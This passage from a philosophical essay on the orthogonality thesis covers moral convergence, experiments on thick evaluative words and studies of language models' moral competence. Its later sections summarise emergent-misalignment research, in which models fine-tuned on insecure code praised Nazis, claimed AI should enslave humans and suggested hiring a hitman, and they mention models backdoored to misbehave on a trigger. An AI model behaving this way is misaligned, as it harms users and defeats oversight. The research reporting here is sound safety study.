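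Then they both see excellent evidence that every ten executions prevent three murders. Now *d* is 0.3, so each gives an execution a value of −0.7, and Anna changes sides. If the evidence had shown that ten executions prevented fifteen murders, Ben would have changed sides instead. In both cases the dispute ends without either changing their values.

A third agent is a machine that has studied the same evidence and knows the figure more precisely than they do. It values an execution at *w* × (*d* − 1), where *w* is the weight it gives each life. It gives lives no weight, so this value is zero whatever *d* is. No discovery about deterrence could give it a reason to support or oppose the death penalty. If its goal is to make paperclips, it will prefer whichever policy leaves it more steel to make them.

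Not everyone is like Anna and Ben. Carla thinks that a murder victim's life should count four times as much as a murderer's. She accepts that *d* is 0.3, but she values an execution at 4 × 0.3 − 1 = 0.2, so she still supports the death penalty. Someone who thinks that murderers deserve to die might support it even if it prevented no murders. A realist may say that one side is weighing lives wrongly, and that more reflection would reveal the mistake. That may be true, but learning the figures on deterrence would not reveal it.

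Even if studies found that people nearly always agree once they accept the same facts, the reason might be that they started with similar values, as Anna and Ben did. Such studies would therefore not show that agents who started with different values would also come to agree.

Human agreement is therefore better evidence about where humans will converge than about all possible minds. That agreement could still count against the likelihood version, because the machines people build may start with something like human values, whether engineers choose those values or the machines absorb them from human writing. The machine that gives lives no weight is enough to establish the possibility version, unless learning some moral truth would change what it gives weight to.

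### Moral truth as something to discover

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog thinks that learning moral truths might change an agent's goals. *The Orthogonality Thesis Is Not Obviously True* opens with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's remark that anyone who accepts a practical version of the thesis cannot regard education and knowledge as "instruments for moral betterment". That seems too strong, because education can improve people who already care somewhat about others, as the evidence improved Anna's view of the death penalty.

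The blogger's main argument is that a good enough general reasoner should discover moral truths in the same way it discovers mathematical ones, which nobody can see or touch. A machine could hardly take over the world without knowing calculus, for example. On this view, people have already discovered moral truths by reasoning. Natural selection shaped them to have children, but it also left them able to reason, and they can now see that it is irrational to ignore a future pain because it will fall on a Tuesday. The blogger considers the orthogonality thesis about as likely to be true as false.

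Parfit's example of the man who does not care about future Tuesdays is a problem for this argument. The man has no false beliefs: he knows exactly how much an operation on Tuesday will hurt, and he knows that Tuesday is an arbitrary part of the calendar. If he is irrational, more information would not make him rational. One reader of the post compared beliefs to a giant spider's web with many clusters, each a consistent and defensible set of views. In this picture, reasoning moves us from wherever we start towards a nearby cluster, with no guarantee that it is the true one, because the true one may not look any more consistent than the others.

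Morality also differs from mathematics in that it places obligations on us. In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) accepts that if moral truths are like mathematical ones, people, machines and extraterrestrials have a decent chance of agreeing about them, but points out that recognising an obligation does not force anyone to fulfil it. People break moral laws every day, which they cannot do with the laws of physics.

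Sekatskaya's own hope is that an AI that truly identified with humane values might choose to keep them once it could rewrite itself. Similarly, if you care about babies, you would refuse a pill that would make you stop caring about them, even if someone offered you a reward and you were sure that nobody would punish you. But by the same reasoning, a paperclip maximiser would refuse a pill that made it care about babies.

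Convergence on moral truth would refute the possibility version only if Häggström's three premises about moral truth held for every sufficiently intelligent agent. If such agents merely tended to discover moral truths and care about them, that would threaten only the likelihood version.

### What people expect of intelligent machines

Many people expect intelligence to make a machine moral. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, by Simon Myers and Jim Everett, reports nine studies of this expectation with 3,895 participants. In one study, British participants read about a scientific breakthrough that took either an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom from very low to superhuman intelligence. Myers and Everett told them to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve one's goals, which is close to Bostrom's sense of the word.

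The participants expected the change to improve moral competence, such as knowing what people consider wrong and predicting which actions would turn out badly. They also expected it to increase moral motivation, such as wanting to help others and avoid harming them. The effect on expected motivation was about twice as large for the AI as for Tom, with standardised effect sizes of 1.07 and 0.56. In another study, however, participants expected greater intelligence to make the AI more dangerous as well as more trustworthy.

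These results are evidence about intuitions, and Myers and Everett say that the orthogonality thesis could be true or false whatever the public believes. They also suggest that the intuition may seem to work at present because more capable AI systems tend to match human moral judgements better, which they attribute largely to deliberate safety training. Someone who attributes it to intelligence instead may expect the same good behaviour from a capable system that never had the training.

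## Experiments on how people use words such as cruel and honest

Much of the dispute over whether "cruel" has an evaluation built into its meaning depends on how contradictory people find a sentence like "That was cruel, but not bad in any way". Philosophers relied on their own intuitions about this for decades, but since 2020 researchers have asked several thousand ordinary speakers about such sentences. If people can easily use the word without evaluating anyone, the second step of the argument from cruelty to caring looks weak.

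### The cancellation test

The researchers borrowed a test from the philosopher Paul Grice, who distinguished what a sentence means from what a speaker suggests by saying it. A host who tells a guest "There is the door" may be suggesting that the guest should leave. Philosophers call such a suggestion a conversational implicature. The host can take it back without contradicting himself by adding that he only meant to point out the door. A woman who calls Tom a bachelor and adds that she isn't saying he is unmarried does contradict herself, because "bachelor" entails "unmarried".

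The same test applies to thick words. The sentence "Amy is cruel, but by that I am not saying something negative about Amy" should sound fine if "cruel" only suggests disapproval, and contradictory if disapproval is part of the word's meaning.

If people heard a contradiction, though, that would not show that the description and evaluation in "cruel" are inseparable. Nobody can call Tom a bachelor and then take back the claim that he is unmarried, yet being unmarried is separable from being a man. A contradiction also would not refute Väyrynen's view that the evaluation is background that speakers take for granted, because background is also hard to take back. "Tom has stopped smoking, but I'm not saying he ever smoked" sounds wrong, even though the speaker's main point is that Tom doesn't smoke now. The test would be more decisive if people heard no contradiction, because that would count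 against both Elstein and Hurka, who put the evaluation in the meaning, and philosophers who think that description and evaluation are inseparable.

### Cruel and honest

*Separability and the Effect of Valence* (Willemsen and Reuter, 2020) reports the first experiment of this kind, a small one with 205 English speakers. Participants rated how far a speaker contradicted herself, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 9 ("definitely yes"). Sentences in which the speaker took back an entailment averaged 7.17, and those in which she took back an implicature averaged 3.74. Thick words averaged 6.49, but positive and negative words differed in a way that no theory had predicted. Negative words such as "cruel" and "rude" averaged 7.17, the same as the entailments, while positive words such as "honest" and "generous" averaged only 5.81.

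Willemsen and Reuter then ran a larger experiment in *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive* (2021). They recruited 868 people, taught them what a contradiction is, and excluded the 89 who failed the training. The remaining 779 each read one type of sentence. The negative words were "cowardly", "cruel", "manipulative", "rude", "selfish" and "vicious", and the positive ones were "compassionate", "courageous", "friendly", "generous", "honest" and "virtuous". Some participants read about a person's behaviour and others about her character.

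These are some of the average ratings, with the thick words applied to behaviour:

| What the speaker says | What she then takes back | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Ann is a widow | that her spouse died | 8.14 |
| Amy's behaviour was cruel | that it was in any way negative | 8.05 |
| Amy's behaviour was compassionate | that it was in any way positive | 6.60 |
| This is a lake | that it consists of water | 6.10 |
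| Amy's behaviour was honest | that it was in any way positive | 5.12 |
| Zoe ate some of the cookies | that she left any | 4.34 |
| There is the door | that you should leave | 2.05 |

Negative words averaged 7.29 for behaviour and 7.21 for character, about the same as entailments at 7.33. Positive words averaged 5.98 and 6.22. Implicatures averaged much lower, at 2.70 for those that depend on a particular context, like the remark about the door, and 3.04 for those that hold in most contexts, like the one about the cookies. In every pair of opposites, people found it harder to take back the criticism than the praise.

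Willemsen and Reuter conclude that the results favour the view that the evaluation is part of a thick word's meaning, although thick words as a whole scored slightly below entailments. This seems right for "cruel", since people found taking back the criticism about as contradictory as calling someone a widow and then denying that her husband had died. The case of "honest" is much less clear, because its average rating was close to the middle of the scale and individual ratings varied widely.

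They deliberately left out words whose evaluation many people reject, such as those connected with religion and sexual morality. This made the experiment cleaner, but Väyrynen's case rests mainly on two words of this kind, "chaste" and "lewd". The results therefore concern words whose evaluation nearly everybody shares, whereas McDowell's outsider doesn't share it.

### Good, bad and ordinary

Neither experiment included thin words such as "good", which are a useful comparison because they express little besides an evaluation. If the test works, calling something good and then taking back the positive evaluation should sound plainly contradictory. Baumgartner, Willemsen and Reuter (2022), in *The polarity effect of evaluative language*, found that the gap between positive and negative words also appears with "good" and "bad". The gap persisted when they changed the form of the sentence, for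 example by making it about people in general.

The gap may arise because people imagine a speaker who thinks Amy was too honest. Such a speaker could deny praising Amy because she meant to criticise her. Willemsen, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluative Deflation, Social Expectations, and the Zone of Moral Indifference*, ruled this out by having the speaker deny saying anything positive or negative and add that she meant the word "in a fully neutral way". They showed 700 English speakers one sentence each. The sentences tested thick words, six thin words (good, great, ideal, bad, awful and terrible) and five descriptive words (pragmatic, ordinary, conventional, expected and coordinated).

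Ratings averaged 5.61 for thick words and 6.66 for thin words, so people found it somewhat harder to use a thin word neutrally. The gap between praise and criticism remained, with positive thick words averaging 4.90, which implies an average of about 6.3 for negative ones. Ratings for negative words and for descriptive words each formed a single cluster. Ratings for positive words formed two, as most people chose a number near one end of the scale or the other and few chose 4, 5 or 6.

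Positive thin words averaged only 5.57, which casts doubt on the test. Many participants apparently thought that a speaker could call an act good without saying anything positive about it. They probably took "saying something positive" to mean giving praise, and thought that people can call something good without praising it, since they are unlikely to have believed that "good" is a neutral description. If so, a middling score for "honest" doesn't show that honesty is a neutral concept.

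### Why praise is easier to take back

Willemsen and Reuter tested three explanations of the gap in their first paper. The simplest is that their negative words were stronger. They asked 399 people how good or bad each kind of behaviour was, or how positive or negative it was to describe someone's behaviour that way. This explanation fails because the positive words were stronger, averaging above 8 on both questions, while the negative words averaged 7.1 and 6.4.

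Another explanation for the gap is that people think of exceptions more easily for virtues than for vices. It is easy to think of someone who was honest when she should have been tactful, or brave in a bad cause, but hard to think of someone who was cruel in a good way. To test this, the researchers asked 212 people how natural it sounded to call something "courageous, but good" or "rude, but bad". They expected this wording to discourage people from thinking of exceptions, so the gap should have disappeared if exceptions caused it. But the positive sentences still averaged 3.81 for naturalness, compared with 2.71 for the negative ones.

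This is weak evidence against the explanation. "Courageous, but good" makes sense mainly to someone who has just remembered that courage can serve a bad cause, so the wording may have encouraged people to think of exceptions. In the larger experiment, people also took longer over positive words than negative ones (7.49 seconds against 6.60 for sentences about behaviour), as we would expect if they were searching for a case that made sense of the sentence. However, Willemsen and Reuter point out that the gap also appears for character, where exceptions are harder to find. An honest character is nearly always a good thing, even though an honest remark may be a mistake.

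Their third explanation is about social norms. A speaker who calls Tom rude without meaning to criticize him may damage his reputation by accident, while calling him friendly without meaning to praise him does little harm. People may therefore be stricter with a speaker who tries to take back a criticism, and express this by saying that she contradicts herself. When 190 people considered whether a speaker who didn't intend the evaluation should have avoided the word, agreement averaged 6.9 for negative words and 5.8 for positive ones.

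But people would also agree with this if criticism were part of what "rude" means, since anyone who doesn't want to say what a word means should choose another word. If the explanation is right, though, the ratings for negative words are inflated, and the score of 8.05 for "cruel" overstates how closely its meaning is tied to disapproval.

In 2024, Willemsen and colleagues proposed a different explanation, based on what we expect of one another. We expect people to be minimally honest and friendly, so someone can call an act friendly and mean only that it met that standard. We don't expect any minimum of cruelty, so calling an act cruel always means that it fell short of what we expect. The researchers asked 340 people how far different behaviours departed from their expectations. On average, behaviour described with a negative word was 1.66 points away from "exactly what I expect", compared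 with 0.91 points for behaviour described with a positive word. People approved of the good behaviour about as strongly as they disapproved of the bad. The difference between approval and disapproval was not significant at the strict threshold the researchers chose, though it would have been at the more usual one.

Then they described two colleagues who meet in a hallway. In one version, Andrew returns Eric's "Good morning". In the other, he also smiles and wishes Eric luck with a presentation. A third colleague calls what Andrew did friendly. In this experiment and a similar one about compassion, with 505 participants altogether, people took the word as much more positive when the behaviour exceeded expectations. The odds that someone would call its use neutral were 4.6 times higher when the behaviour merely met expectations. But wishing someone luck is also friendlier than saying "Good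 morning", and the researchers concede that this difference alone might explain the result.

They prefer their explanation to the one about social norms because the ratings form two clusters. They argue that a stricter norm for criticism should only shift everybody's ratings, whereas two clusters suggest that positive words have two uses. This doesn't obviously follow. Whether a speaker contradicts herself is close to a yes-or-no question, even on a nine-point scale, so people who disagreed about the answer would form two clusters whatever their reason for disagreeing.

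### Other languages and written English

The same small group of researchers ran all these experiments, and all the participants were native English speakers, mostly from rich Western countries. *Thickness is more than affective valence* (2026) covers English, Dutch and Italian, and includes words like "smart" and "tasty" as well as moral ones. It combines the cancellation test with a task in which people fill in a missing word and with data on which words people associate with each other. It reports no reliable difference between positive and negative thick words, or between moral, intellectual and aesthetic ones. So the gap may depend on which words researchers choose, and it is not yet a sound basis for a theory of praise and blame.

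The same paper compared thick words with descriptive words that are equally pleasant or unpleasant. The thick words still behaved differently, so the evaluation in "cruel" seems to be more than an unpleasant feeling that comes with the word. However, *An experimental and computational study of thick terms* (2022) found that a word's pleasantness and the words it tends to occur with both predict how easily people can take back its evaluation.

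Reuter, Baumgartner and Willemsen (2023), in *Tracing thick and thin concepts through corpora*, looked for a way to distinguish evaluative adjectives from other adjectives in written and spoken American English. One dictionary that scores words by how positive they are gives "sunny" and "honest" the same score, +0.76, although calling a day sunny isn't a judgment of conduct. They proposed that "truly" and "really" bring out an evaluation, so "truly honest" should be more common than "truly sunny". They tested this on 20 thick adjectives, 6 thin ones, 10 like "sunny" and 9 plain descriptions such as "wooden". The two modifiers did distinguish the thick and thin adjectives from the rest.

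An observer could therefore find out which words a community uses to evaluate just by counting pairs of words, without sharing or sympathizing with its values or even knowing what the words mean. This is a small part of what McDowell's outsider would need to learn, though it falls well short of knowing which acts are cruel.

### Cruelty as a reason not to act

One set of experiments comes closer to testing motivation. In Willemsen and Martens's *Does Evaluative Language Provide Reasons to Act?*, 400 people read about Sally, who is making a difficult decision and lists what counts for and against each option. Beside one option she writes, for example, "Doing this would be cruel". Participants rated how much the remark would count for or against that option, from −4 (strongly against) to 4 (strongly in favour). Negative thick words averaged −2.43 and negative thin words −2.29, so words like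 "cruel" counted against an option about as much as words like "bad" or "wrong". Descriptive words such as "ordinary" and "pragmatic" averaged 1.11. The results were similar when a friend made the remark to Sally.

In a further experiment, a speaker said, for example, that what Robin did was cruel, but that she wasn't saying Robin should have acted differently. Willemsen and Martens report that speakers can easily withdraw the suggestion that there was a reason to act differently. They conclude that this suggestion is probably a conversational implicature and not part of the word's meaning. If so, "cruel" is more closely tied to disapproval than to advice about what to do, which makes it harder to argue that understanding the word leads to avoiding cruelty.

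However, testing their sentence may not show whether speakers can deny that cruelty is any reason at all against an act. A doctor might say that it was cruel to keep a dying man's family out of his room during an epidemic, but that the hospital should not have acted differently, because letting them in would have killed other patients. She still thinks the cruelty was a reason against the rule, but that a stronger reason outweighed it. To find out whether speakers can deny even that, researchers would have to test a sentence like "That was cruel, but I'm not saying that this counts against it even slightly".

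The experiments with Sally don't show that people who understand "cruel" are motivated to avoid cruelty either. Participants were predicting how someone would make a decision, and they had no reason to think that Sally was unusual. If the story had said that she was a torturer choosing a method, they might well have expected her to count cruelty in an option's favour. If the skilled interrogator took part in these studies, he would presumably give "cruel" an 8 or a 9 on the cancellation test, since he too knows that the word is a criticism.

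Testing McDowell's claim would take a different kind of experiment. Researchers could invent a community with its own word for some virtue and teach the word to two groups of people, using the same examples of virtuous acts. They would explain to one group what the community admires about these acts, and tell the other only which acts the word applies to. Then both groups would try to apply the word to new cases. If the second group did just as well, McDowell would be wrong about that word. Researchers could also include people who understood the community's values and found them repellent, to see whether rejecting an evaluation makes a word harder to use.

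## Experiments on language models

A language model learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of human writing, so researchers can use it to roughly test McDowell's claim about the outsider. If a model can predict which acts people will call cruel or rude, one may be able to master such words without caring whether an act is cruel or rude. Researchers have also trained models to behave badly, which gives more direct evidence about whether a model can be competent without being decent.

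### Applying the words to new cases

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3 was only slightly better than chance at matching words like "honest", "humble" and "brave" to actions such as returning the extra money when a shop assistant gives too much change.

Takeshita and Rzepka (2025), in *JETHICS*, set a similar task in Japanese. They collected 19,920 items that each pair an action with a character trait, and a model has to decide whether the action shows the trait. Ignoring an injured cat by the roadside, for example, does not show humility. A model gets credit for an action only if it is right about every trait paired with it. Guessing succeeds 3.1 per cent of the time, which is the chance of guessing five yes-or-no answers correctly. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, succeeded 44.5 per cent of the time. A model that got 85 per cent of single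 answers right would score about the same if its mistakes were independent. Agreement among the people who checked the items was 0.59, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect.

Models do better at predicting what people will find inappropriate. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues combined 37 behaviours, such as crying, flirting and belching, with 15 situations, such as a job interview or a bus ride. They asked 555 Americans to rate the combinations for appropriateness from 0 to 9, and GPT-4.5 to estimate the average ratings. Its estimates were closer to the averages than any participant's own ratings. GPT-5, released later, was more accurate than 97.8 per cent of the participants.

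The comparison favours the models somewhat, because the participants gave their own ratings rather than guessing the average. Strimling and colleagues reply that someone who rates belching at a job interview is mostly reporting a shared standard, not a personal taste. The models also made similar mistakes to one another. GPT-4.5 predicted that Americans would rate reading in church at 2.73, but they rated it at 6.43, perhaps because they were thinking of hymn books.

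*Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) tested how well three models recognise the values expressed in a text. The models labelled more than 100,000 tweets, Reddit comments and news extracts for values concerning harm, cheating, betrayal, subversion or degradation, or their opposites. Human annotators often disagreed, so the researchers estimated the right answers from everyone's labels and from how reliable each annotator seemed to be. The models typically ranked among the top quarter of annotators. They missed 19.4 per cent of the cases where a value was present, while people missed 52.7 per cent, but the models raised more false alarms (16.1 per cent against 10.1).

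Some failures come from missing information. In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), a model that labelled styles of politeness agreed with the researchers on 91 per cent of one set of remarks, but with the human labels on only 70 per cent of another. In the second set it recognised just one of 14 indirect criticisms. The model was given only the remarks, while the people who labelled that set also knew what each speaker privately thought. They could therefore tell that "It was interesting" was a criticism when the speaker had given the performance 0 out of 3.

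### Persian politeness

A study of Iranian etiquette comes closest to McDowell's thought experiment, because it compares insiders and outsiders on the same cases. Taarof is a Persian system of ritual politeness in which people often don't mean what they say. If a taxi driver in Iran tells a passenger that the ride is free, the passenger should insist on paying. Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025), in *We Politely Insist*, wrote 450 role-play scenarios and had native speakers check them. They then compared five models with three groups of 11 people. These are the results for scenarios that call for taarof:

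| Who replied | Replies that met Persian expectations |
|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% |
| Five models, in English | 34–42% |
| DeepSeek V3, in English | 36.6% |
| DeepSeek V3, in Persian | 68.6% |

The human outsiders did badly, as McDowell would expect, and so did the models when tested in English. Llama 3 was polite by ordinary standards in about 84 per cent of its replies, but met Persian expectations in only about 42 per cent. A reply that thanks the taxi driver for waiving the fare, without insisting on paying, is polite by ordinary standards but fails Persian ones.

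But DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, nearly doubled its score when the researchers wrote to it in Persian, and scored higher than the heritage speakers. It had probably already learned the custom, and English prompts led it to reply as an English speaker would. The change of language can hardly have made it admire taarof. The test also measures what a model does, which may differ from what it has learned, just as a tourist who has read about taarof may still reply "Thank you so much." Further training on a few hundred examples improved Llama 3 substantially, so it could learn much of what it lacked from such examples.

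### Have the models learned the evaluations too?

These results seem to support Hare, who expected that a hard-bitten observer could easily predict what others would call kind. A language model has no upbringing, yet it can learn to apply evaluative words and norms, often about as well as an ordinary person. If it does so without caring about anything, then mastering those words and norms doesn't require caring.

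A defender of McDowell can reply that a language model isn't much of an outsider, because it was trained on novels, apologies, obituaries and letters to advice columns, in which insiders explain what they admire and what disgusts them. McDowell's outsider doesn't try to understand why people admire what they do, whereas training a model to predict the next sentence of a eulogy pushes it to learn why. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026), GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the desirability of 100 character traits, and their ratings closely tracked those of large human samples. So the models had learned the evaluations along with the descriptions.

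I think this reply succeeds as a defence of McDowell, but it doesn't help the critic of the orthogonality thesis much. The critic has to show more than that a machine must learn our evaluations to use our words, because Williams's observer also learns a community's evaluations and can do so without adopting them.

Putnam's view faces a bigger problem, since he thought that nobody could acquire an ethical concept without at some time sharing the outlook behind it. Either the models are a counterexample or training on human text counts as a way of sharing an outlook, but we can't tell which from their scores.

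Researchers can also look inside a model to see whether it separates description from evaluation. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) studied 14 fairly small models using pairs of phrases that differ by a word or two, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. They used a first set of moral pairs to find the attention heads (parts of the network that bring in information from earlier words) that most affected each model's moral verdicts. Then they wrote new pairs, some differing morally and others in prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence.

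The same heads mattered for every kind of verdict. Their share of the total effect was as large for the non-moral pairs as for the moral ones when the prompt contained the word "morally", and slightly larger when it didn't. Yet the models could also distinguish the standards. When asked which standard a pair involved, they preferred the annotators' answer 81 to 92 per cent of the time.

So these models seem to combine a general sense of better and worse with information about which standard applies. This fits Elstein and Hurka's analyses, where a thick concept contains a thin evaluation, better than the view that "cruel" and "rude" each express their own evaluation. The evidence is modest, partly because the same heads also responded when something good or bad happened to someone and nobody's conduct was in question. Removing the information about the moral standard also weakened moral verdicts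 by 2 to 11 per cent in seven of eight models, so the evaluation and the standard aren't completely separate. And a network might store a concept in two parts even if philosophers could never define it that way.

### A model trained to write insecure code

A model could predict ethical verdicts whatever its motives, so it helps to look at what happens when training changes how a model behaves. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (*Nature*, January 2026; first released in February 2025), Betley, Warncke and colleagues gave GPT-4o further training (fine-tuning) on 6,000 coding tasks. In each example, a user asks for help with a program, and the reply is code with a security flaw and no warning about it.

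The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. It praised Nazi ideology, claimed that AI should enslave humans, and suggested hiring a hitman to someone who was fed up with her husband. On a selected set of eight questions, 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, meaning they conflicted with human values. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

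Betley and colleagues then trained three other groups of models for comparison. They trained the first on secure code, the second to comply with harmful requests, as a "jailbroken" model does, and the third on the same insecure code, but with the user asking for it, for example to teach a class. None of these models became misaligned in the same way as the model from the main experiment. That model still usually refused openly harmful requests, so its training had not simply removed its safeguards.

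The classroom version matters most for thick concepts. A locksmith who knowingly sells a customer a faulty lock betrays her, but if she teaches lock-picking and asked for a faulty lock, he is being helpful. Likewise, both datasets contained the same code, but training on them had different effects depending on whether the code betrayed the user. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model generalizes the apparent intention behind the examples.

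The effect also appears without training on code. The researchers trained GPT-4o on lists of numbers that a model had produced when instructed to be evil. The training data left out those instructions, but the lists often contained numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666 and 911. GPT-4o again became misaligned, especially when the researchers phrased their questions like the training examples. Other teams also produced misalignment by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Up to 40 per cent of those models' answers were misaligned.

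The effect also appears without the training that companies use to make models helpful and safe. A base model, which has only learned to predict text, became misaligned after training on insecure code. Whatever connects insecure code with praise for Nazis apparently formed while the model was learning to predict human writing.

### Why narrow training spreads

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) report that experts in a survey failed to predict the effect (*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, ICLR). Most people would probably have guessed beforehand that a model would learn only what its examples teach, since that seems simpler.

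They found that a model can learn the narrow lesson, but only with help. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts a model to reduce its loss, which measures how badly it predicts the training examples. Soligo and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the original model's answers, and this produced models that had learned the narrow task without becoming bad in general. They could then compare the two solutions:

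- The general solution was more efficient, because it achieved a lower loss.
- It was also more stable, because random disturbances to the model damaged it less.
- It had more influence on how the model predicts ordinary text.

One way to understand this is that the narrow solution requires the model to give bad medical advice and also to recognise when to stop. Similarly, an actor might find it easier to play a scoundrel than a kind, truthful doctor who lies only about antibiotics.

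The general solution can also be recognised inside the model. At each step, a model represents a text as a long list of numbers, called activations. A "direction" is a particular way of changing those numbers together. Soligo and colleagues found that models trained on different bad datasets converge on the same direction for general misalignment, and that researchers can use it to control the behaviour.

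*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces the bad behaviour to a small set of directions in the model's activations, which exist before the bad training starts and seem to represent a type of character. Four unrelated kinds of bad data share these directions. Removing them from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding them to a model that had never had the bad training raised the rate to as much as 45.4 per cent. Bad fine-tuning may therefore work more by selecting a bad character the model had already learned to portray than by teaching the model to be bad.

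However, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that some questions bring out much more bad behaviour than others, and that a model's activations before the bad training help predict which ones.

### Whether the models stayed capable

If Railton is right that ethical and general learning have a common root, a model that turns bad should also become less able. The experiments only partly answer whether this happens. According to the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, GPT-4o scored every answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment. The researchers discarded answers that scored below 50 for coherence and counted the rest as misaligned if they scored below 30 for alignment, so the misaligned answers were not gibberish.

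Coherence is a low standard, however. GPT-4o's instructions allowed full marks for coherence even when an answer was completely incorrect, so a model could lose much of its skill at mathematics or medicine and still pass easily. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the usual misalignment score changes substantially with the choice of judge and does not separate misalignment from a general loss of capability. The paper introduces a benchmark that measures eight kinds of bad behaviour and reports capability separately, as a test of Railton's hypothesis requires. For now, we can conclude that models can turn bad and remain fluent, but not that they do so without losing any capability.

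There is better evidence that corrupted models keep some of their ethical knowledge. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports an experiment on a version of Llama 3.3 trained on risky financial advice. The training raised the model's rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 per cent and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent. The researchers then took the direction for honesty from the original model and added it to the corrupted one. This raised the honesty score to between 74 and 80 per cent, depending on the method, which is above the original model's score, and reduced misaligned answers to between 20 and 25 per cent. The corrupted model still had a representation of honesty, and adding the direction was enough to make the model use it.

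Stronger models tend to be easier to corrupt in this way. Betley and colleagues found almost no emergent misalignment in the weaker models they tested, but rates of about 20 per cent in GPT-4o and 50 per cent in GPT-4.1. Other teams found that the rate rises with model size in the Qwen and Llama families but not in Gemma. The trend may not hold for the much stronger models that now exist, but the results so far are evidence against the view that intelligence protects a model from bad influences.

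The supplement's explanation is that working out the malicious intention behind a set of examples takes fairly advanced reasoning. A dim apprentice whose master teaches him to short-change old women may learn only to do that, while a bright one realises that the business is dishonest. On this account, the stronger model becomes worse because it understands the examples better, which is the opposite of what the argument from cruelty to caring would lead us to expect.

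### Entangled with what?

Some critics of the orthogonality thesis will still find these results encouraging. Insecure code, bad advice about kayaking and praise for Nazis have little in common that can be described in neutral terms, yet training a model to produce either of the first two can lead it to produce the third. Values seem to be linked, so that an engineer can't change one without affecting the rest.

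Other experiments also find bundles. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) asked people and models to rate the grammar of sentences about good and bad deeds. The morality of the deeds did not affect people's ratings. But one small model, Qwen2.5 7B, gave a grammatically perfect sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop −3.77 on a scale from −10 to 10, and gave 9.29 to a sentence about spending one's retirement savings on clean water for villages. Many other open-weight models made the same kind of mistake, though the closed commercial models mostly did not. Intervening on the models' internal direction for morality made their non-moral ratings more accurate.

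All of these bundles tie values to other values. The orthogonality thesis is about whether values are tied to intelligence, and the evidence suggests they are not. Researchers can make the same model helpful or malicious by moving it along one direction. Betley and colleagues trained models that behave badly only when a trigger, such as a particular word, appears in the user's message. Such a model contains the same information about people with or without the trigger, which changes only how the model uses that information. In this respect the model resembles the skilled interrogator, who understands what hurts people and is not deterred by that understanding from hurting them.

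The bundles of traits may come from human writing. In novels and news reports, someone who sabotages a customer's software is also likely to be a liar and a bully, so learning these traits together helps a program predict text. A machine that learned in some other way might not bundle them. The narrow solutions that Soligo and colleagues found show that even today's models can be bad in one respect and decent in others, if someone deliberately trains them that way.

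That extra difficulty does bear on the likelihood version of the thesis. If engineers keep building machines from human text, the easiest goals to produce may be those of recognisable human characters. Wanting only paperclips falls outside the range from saint to villain, so it might be hard to train a model to want that. Good behaviour also seems to generalise. Betley and colleagues cite work in which a little further training on good examples, even for a narrow task in an unrelated field, notably reduced misalignment. This gives some hope that decent models will be easy to make, but villainous ones are easy to make too.

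How far any of this applies to final goals is disputed, since language models may not have final goals. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless*, argue that words need certain intentions behind them to have literal meaning, and that language models can't plausibly have the right ones. If so, a model that writes "that was cruel" hasn't called anything cruel, and so isn't an outsider who has mastered the word. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, criticise several arguments meant to debunk the idea that models have minds. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace such disputes to deep disagreements about what language and cognition are, which more benchmark scores are unlikely to resolve.

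Even people who think models can have goals should hesitate to attribute one to the corrupted GPT-4o. Betley and colleagues describe emergent misalignment as diffuse and not directed at any goal. The model recommended murder in one conversation, but about four in five of its answers to the test questions were not bad enough to count as misaligned. An agent that wanted to harm people for its own sake would be more consistent, or at least have a reason for holding back.

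## Field and historical studies of moral disagreement between cultures

Some societies have allowed parents to kill unwanted newborns, and others have punished this as murder. Perhaps people in both would agree if they knew the same facts and lived in the same conditions. If many such disagreements would remain even then, there may be no shared human view for a well-informed machine to reach.

### Why it is hard to rule out a factual explanation

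The American philosopher Charles Stevenson distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. As Faerna (2008) explains in *Moral Disagreement and the "Fact/Value Entanglement"*, Stevenson thought that moral disputes typically involve both. To show that two cultures differ in their values, a researcher must therefore show that people in both hold the same beliefs about an act and still judge it differently.

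Suppose a traveller reports that the people of an island leave their sick grandparents on a beach to die. The islanders may care less about old people than the traveller does, which would be a difference in values. But they may share the traveller's values and believe that people who die on the beach join their ancestors and people who die indoors do not. Or food may be so scarce that feeding the old would starve the children, and the traveller's neighbours might do the same if they were that short of food.

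Anthropologists have described many such customs. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology*, the American moral philosopher Richard Brandt found that their reports often gave little guidance on how far a moral difference depended on religious or cosmological beliefs, so he did his own fieldwork.

### Brandt and the Hopi

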